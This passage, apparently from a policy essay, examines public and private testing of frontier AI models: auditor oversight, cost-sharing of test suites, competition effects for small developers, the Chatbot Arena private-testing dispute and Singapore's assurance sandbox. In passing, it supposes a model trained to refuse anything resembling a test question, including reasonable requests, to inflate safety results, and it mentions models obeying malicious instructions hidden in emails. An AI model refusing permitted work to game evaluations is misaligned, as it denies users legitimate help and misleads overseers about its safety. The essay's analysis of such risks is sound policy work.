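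When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Most frontier developers are American, so officials will probably consider such threats when deciding whether to fine one. Private testers depend less on any government, but they could still be affected if their clients are under the same pressure.

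### Private testers under public supervision

Public and private testers can make up for some of each other's weaknesses if a public body writes the testing methods, licenses private testers to do most of the work, and repeats some of their tests itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies' accounts. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards.

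The public body could deter careless work by repeating even a minority of the tests. Suppose a private tester writes 20 reports a year and four contain serious mistakes. If the public body picks five at random and its own tests reliably reveal such mistakes, it has a 72% chance of finding at least one. If it picks ten, the chance rises to 96%. The public body could also keep some tasks secret, so that neither the private testers nor the developers could prepare for them.

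The European system already has parts of this arrangement. The Code describes who counts as a qualified evaluator, companies arrange the tests, and Article 92 gives the AI Office the power to test a model itself. But the Office does not license evaluators, and its Article 92 power is meant for investigating a developer or a systemic risk, so it might not cover routine checks on an evaluator's work. Illinois has no testers of its own and receives only redacted reports. It could begin by requiring auditors to show their working papers to a public institute with suitable security.

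A supervisor would also need enough private testers to choose from. If only three firms can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, the supervisor may hesitate to withdraw a licence from one of them. Politicians could still influence the methods or the choice of licence holders, although suppressing an unwelcome result would be harder if several firms had the right to publish their own results.

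Some tests should probably stay with governments, either because they use classified information or because the complete set of tasks would also be useful to a terrorist.

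## Whether public testing helps smaller developers compete

Supporters of public testing sometimes argue that it also helps competition. A smaller developer, meaning one without the money and staff of the largest AI companies, has trouble proving that its model is safe when customers have never heard of the company. A good result from a trusted institute could provide that proof. Bommasani and colleagues list competition, accountability and public trust among the things that greater transparency can advance.

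The argument depends on four claims:

1. Buyers can't judge a model's safety themselves.
2. A public test that they trust can show them how safe it is.
3. Small developers can take the test on the same terms as large ones.
4. Buyers and regulators act on the result.

There is good evidence from other markets that certificates affect what people buy and help lesser-known sellers most. But tests of frontier models mostly lack the equal terms that NIST offers face recognition vendors. No known study has measured whether a public AI test won a small developer any customers.

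### Why developers' own results are not enough

A company that tries a chatbot soon learns whether it writes good summaries, but can't easily learn whether it would obey a malicious instruction hidden in an email until an attacker sends one. Economists call products whose quality is hard to judge even after use "credence goods". *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on such markets and notes that buyers most often rely on brands and past experience. Both favour companies that buyers already know.

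Hiring a specialist helps, but specialists find testing difficult too. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS says that running tests is the easy part, and that choosing them and interpreting the results is hard (AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*). Saerbeck sells this service, but institutes have found similar difficulties with their own tests.

In theory, developers could solve the problem by publishing results that buyers can check. Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. Buyers know the scores but not which developer has which, so they assume that any developer that doesn't publish has the average score of 70. The developer with 90 therefore publishes. The average of the other four is 65, so the one with 80 publishes too, which lowers the average of the rest to 60. This continues until only the worst developer hasn't published, and buyers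 can work out its score as well. Economists call this unravelling, and public tests would be unnecessary if it worked reliably.

Dranove and Jin explain why voluntary disclosure of quality often fails. For it to work, publishing has to cost nothing, quality has to fit on a single scale, sellers have to know their own quality, and buyers have to draw the right conclusion when a seller publishes nothing. AI safety meets none of these conditions fully, and cost probably matters most for small developers. If a proper test costs millions of dollars, a small developer with a safe model may publish nothing because it can't afford one, and buyers can't tell it from a careless developer. A cheap public test would give buyers more reason to suspect developers that publish no results, which would help careful small developers and hurt careless ones.

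Forcing developers to publish their own results could make them test less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that studies fewer side effects because it would have to disclose whatever it found. A public tester avoids this problem if it decides for itself how thoroughly to test.

### What certificates did in other markets

The best evidence that certificates help lesser-known sellers comes from eBay. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014) studied the "top rated seller" badge on eBay's British site. Sellers gain and lose the badge abruptly, so the economists could compare identical items that the same seller offered at the same price with and without it. Their data included 1.6 million such comparisons from nearly 23,000 sellers.

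The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7%, for example from 20% to 21.4%. Buyers would pay about 89p more for a £14 item if the seller had a badge. The effect was 45% greater for sellers with relatively short records than for those with long ones. It was also greater where few other sellers had badges and where no small group of sellers dominated the market. A small AI developer might therefore gain most from a public test while few competitors have results.

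Part of that gain would be business taken from competitors. When more eBay sellers in a category got badges, other sellers' sales fell, and sellers who already had badges lost the most. If every serious developer passed the same safety test, passing would bring little extra business.

An eBay badge is also much simpler than a safety report, and buyers see it next to the product when they choose. New sellers can't get one immediately. When eBay introduced the badge, sellers needed at least 100 transactions in the previous 12 months, according to the American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023). *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, by Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, notes that badges can be a barrier to entry. A test of an AI model needn't require a sales record, so in this respect it should be fairer to new companies.

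Hui and colleagues also found that the pass mark affects who benefits. When eBay replaced an easier badge with this stricter one in 2009, the best and worst sellers gained and those in the middle lost. The earlier example of five developers shows why. With a pass mark of 65, three developers pass, with an average score of 80, and the two that fail average 55. If the pass mark rises to 85, only the best developer passes, and the other four average 65. Buyers who see only the certificate then lower their estimate of the developer that scored 70 from 80 to 65, and raise their estimate of the worst developer from 55 to 65.

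A strict certificate could hurt a small developer whose model is fairly safe but not among the safest. Publishing every score with its margin of error would avoid this, as long as buyers read the scores.

Buyers often don't know about public ratings. Dranove and Jin report that most patients are unaware of published hospital ratings. Some hospitals also improved their ratings by avoiding the sickest patients. An AI developer could similarly improve its test results by training its model to refuse anything that resembles a test question, including reasonable requests. Other ratings have had clearer benefits. Elfenbein and colleagues cite research in which hygiene grades for Los Angeles restaurants led customers to cleaner places and reduced foodborne illness. They also cite a study of the review site Yelp, whose ratings had little effect on sales at chain restaurants. Customers presumably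 knew the chains already, which suggests that outside ratings matter most for unfamiliar businesses.

Published reviews may also have helped foreign newcomers beat much larger companies. According to Dranove and Jin, the conventional wisdom is that strong reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in America in the 1970s. This is plausible, but it is much weaker evidence than the eBay study because Japanese cars had other attractions.

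### A test suite that 20 developers share

Suppose a suite of safety tests costs $2 million to build and $10,000 to run on one model. A developer that builds and runs its own suite pays $2.01 million. If 20 developers split the cost of building one suite equally, each pays $110,000, including the cost of running it on one model. The table compares these costs with the yearly revenue of a small developer and a large one.

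| Arrangement | Cost per developer | Share of $20 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each builds its own suite | $2,010,000 | 10.05% | 0.01005% |
| Twenty share one suite | $110,000 | 0.55% | 0.00055% |
| The government builds it | $10,000 | 0.05% | 0.00005% |

Sharing saves each developer $1.9 million. That matters little to the large company, but it is 9.5% of the small one's revenue and could pay for several engineers. Together, the 20 developers spend $2.2 million instead of $40.2 million.

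As a share of revenue, the small developer still pays a thousand times as much as the large one. The developers could reduce this difference by dividing the cost of building the suite in proportion to revenue. If ten were small and ten large, each small developer would pay about $200 towards building the suite, plus $10,000 to run it.

These figures leave out costs that developers can't share. If each developer also spent $500,000 of staff time preparing its model and fixing problems found in testing, the small developer's total cost would be 3.05% of revenue with a shared suite and 12.55% without one. New versions of the model need new tests, and a suite loses value once its questions leak.

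AISI's hacking tests have a similar cost structure to the example. One of them, Zero Energy, took months to build but was cheap to run. Work specific to one company is different, as no other developer could have reused most of METR and Redwood Research's costly investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI.

Published estimates of compliance costs are scarce. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimates that meeting a draft of the European rules would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. The highest percentage, about 19 times the lowest, presumably applies to the smaller models. At 1.34%, a developer that invested $150 million in a model would pay $2.01 million, the same as building the suite alone in the example.

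The Future Society called these costs negligible and recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were considering. It published its estimate before the EU agreed the final law. The estimate compares costs with investment, so the percentages don't show what share of revenue a small company would pay. The estimate is useful as a rough guide but needs checking against what developers have spent since the rules took effect.

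### Who gets tested

NIST tests any vendor's face recognition software for free, but the institutes that test frontier models work mostly with the largest developers, under agreements with them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's operating model centers on access to the world's most advanced models before their release.

Focusing on the most capable models makes sense for safety, since the institutes have few staff and those models are probably the most dangerous. But it may make it harder for smaller developers to compete, not easier. The largest companies get free help from some of the best testers in the world and can tell customers that governments have examined their products. A small developer with a less capable model has no comparable service to apply to.

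An institute can test a small developer's open-weight model without asking the developer, but then the developer doesn't choose the tests or the timing. Most published American reports on particular developers' models have been about Chinese models, so a smaller American developer can't count on getting a public result either.

Close contact with the government may bring developers further advantages. Early access under the June executive order immediately benefits the "trusted partners", which are customers, not small AI developers, but it could also help the developers whose models those partners receive early. A power company that spends weeks adapting its defences to one model has a reason to stay with its developer.

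Large developers also had more say in how the scheme works, since three of them commented on a draft of the framework. The Federation of American Scientists wants the criteria for partners to depend on what an organisation does. A small security firm could then qualify without connections in government, but the change wouldn't get a small developer's model tested.

Government attention can also harm a developer, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed, and developers whose models fall below the threshold avoid the review altogether. It is unclear whether the scheme has, on balance, strengthened the largest developers' position.

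### Exemptions and the charge of regulatory capture

Compulsory tests burden small developers more because the cost depends little on a company's size. Legislators can exempt small developers, as Illinois does for companies below a revenue limit. The exemption saves them money but leaves them without an audit report to show customers, while their largest competitors get a new one every year.

The missing report may not be a great loss, because the audit doesn't check whether a model is safe (METR, 2026). But a test of the model itself could be useful. The simplest solution is to exempt small developers from the duty and let them use a public test for free. Those that thought a result would help them could volunteer, and the others would pay nothing.

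Some critics suspect that large AI companies support regulation because it hurts smaller rivals. In the example above, a rule that made every developer build its own test suite would cost the small company 10% of its revenue and the large one 0.01%. The large company might gain more from a rival closing than it spent on the tests. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs". Regulatory capture is when companies get regulators to serve the industry instead of the public. According to Dranove and Jin, economists have long debated whether licences and minimum standards assure quality, control who can enter a market, or do both.

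In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that Anthropic had supported an exemption from California's frontier AI law for developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

Amodei's reply rebuts much of the charge, because a law can't directly raise the costs of companies it doesn't cover. But a successful start-up may eventually reach the limit, and legislators could lower it. Large companies can also influence what a test measures, so that it suits methods they already use. An exempt developer would then have trouble if customers demanded the same test.

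The New York case fits the charge poorly. Industry influence there helped to remove a requirement for yearly audits, which suggests that at least some companies saw audits mainly as a burden on themselves. The case also fits an older theory, described by Dranove and Jin, that disclosure laws are hard to pass because their benefits are spread over millions of consumers while the costs fall on a few sellers with strong reasons to resist.

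A company's motives for supporting a test don't determine whether the test helps competition. Small developers could benefit from a free test that any developer can enter, even if a large company supported it for selfish reasons. An expensive compulsory test could hurt them despite everyone's good intentions.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Rules that are the same for everyone may still favour companies with more money. Chatbot Arena, a private ranking that began in 2023, became the best-known leaderboard for AI models. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores, using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model:

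chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model with a 50-point lead would win about 57% of the votes against the other model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the version they released. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories.

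Testing many versions can raise the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score contains some random error, so the highest one is usually an overestimate. If the standard error is ten points, the best of 27 equally good versions will on average score about 20 points too high.

LMArena, which ran the ranking, argues in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the real effect is small and temporary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected the gain to disappear as new votes came in. A model with an 11-point lead would win less than 52% of head-to-head votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested a much larger gain, but their paper is inconsistent, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena also objected that Singh and colleagues had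 chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily.

Singh and colleagues also entered their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena is right that this is within the margin of error, since identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between, and that gap is harder to explain by chance.

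New votes correct for luck in a version's score, but they don't remove real differences between versions. LMArena approves of developers finding their best version, and users benefit if the version that wins votes is also more useful. But a company that can afford to train 27 candidates is far more likely to find a popular one than a start-up with only one.

Large developers also got more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can train on this data. In one experiment, training on more Arena data raised a model's win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this benchmark has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the Arena itself.

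Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues suspected that only certain developers knew they could test multiple versions.

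The site, now called Arena, has since made the rule explicit. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, lets all developers test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes should remove most of the effect of luck, but developers with more versions to try still have an advantage.

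Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many private versions each developer can have at a time, for example to three. NIST's face recognition tests already have similar rules on repeated submissions and withdrawals. A public institute that opened its tests to small AI developers would need rules like these as much as a low price.

### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

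Singapore has tried to make outside testing easier to get, though not only for small companies. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by the government's media and technology regulator, matches organisations that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a first round with 17 organisations and 16 testers between February and May 2025. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore. Participants ranged from Standard Chartered bank and Changi Airport to lesser-known companies such as Checkmate, which checks suspicious messages for scams.

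The foundation turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total seems to include the 17 applications from the pilot, because the latest group had 13.

A small company that joins AI Verify Foundation's testing sandbox can get free guidance and introductions to testers, though the testers may charge for their work. The foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says the organisers were working towards paying part of these fees, with testing in Singapore as one condition. Afterwards the company gets a published case study, which may bring some publicity. But the test results stay confidential and the sandbox gives no certificate, so buyers can't use the sandbox to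 compare products.

The sandbox tests finished applications, not the models they run on. It could help a small company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model, but it doesn't give a small model developer test results for its model.

The pilot also gives reason to doubt that buyers would make much use of a public score for a model. Participants cared most about accuracy, compliance with their own industry's rules, and harmful content. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to test for harmful content in public-facing applications. A hospital that uses a model to summarise medical reports needs to know whether the summaries are accurate, and it can learn very little about that from the model's score on a hacking or weapons test. A public result might still help a small developer get onto a shortlist, but the hospital would have to do its own tests before buying.

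Singapore's next step is to accredit the testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* plans no fees, but applicants have to show that they are financially sustainable, which could be difficult for a new firm. Each accreditation is valid for 12 months and does not guarantee that the AI systems a firm tests are safe.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose something similar for Britain. They expect AISI's free Inspect software to lower costs for new testing firms, and think certification would help those firms win contracts. Both plans are mainly about competition between testers. Developers might later benefit if more testers lead to lower prices, but neither plan includes evidence of that.

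### How to find out whether it works

Singapore's figures are counts of participants, and there are no known measurements of any effect on their sales, prices or market share. Evidence from face recognition is similarly weak, because something other than NIST's tests may have attracted the new vendors. For frontier models, small developers have hardly any public results to study.

Researchers could apply the eBay study's method to AI models. Cloud companies sell models from many developers and record how much customers use each one. If an institute began testing small developers' models, economists could measure how use of each model changed after the institute published its result, and compare that with the change for similar untested models. They would have to account for price cuts and new versions, which often matter more to customers than a safety result.

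A lottery would give clearer evidence. The institute could offer free tests, take applications from more developers than it could test, and choose among them at random. After a year, economists could compare the revenue of the developers it tested with that of the applicants it didn't choose. They would need many developers or a large effect, because revenue varies so much among young companies. With only 20 developers, they could easily miss an effect as small as the 7% increase on eBay.
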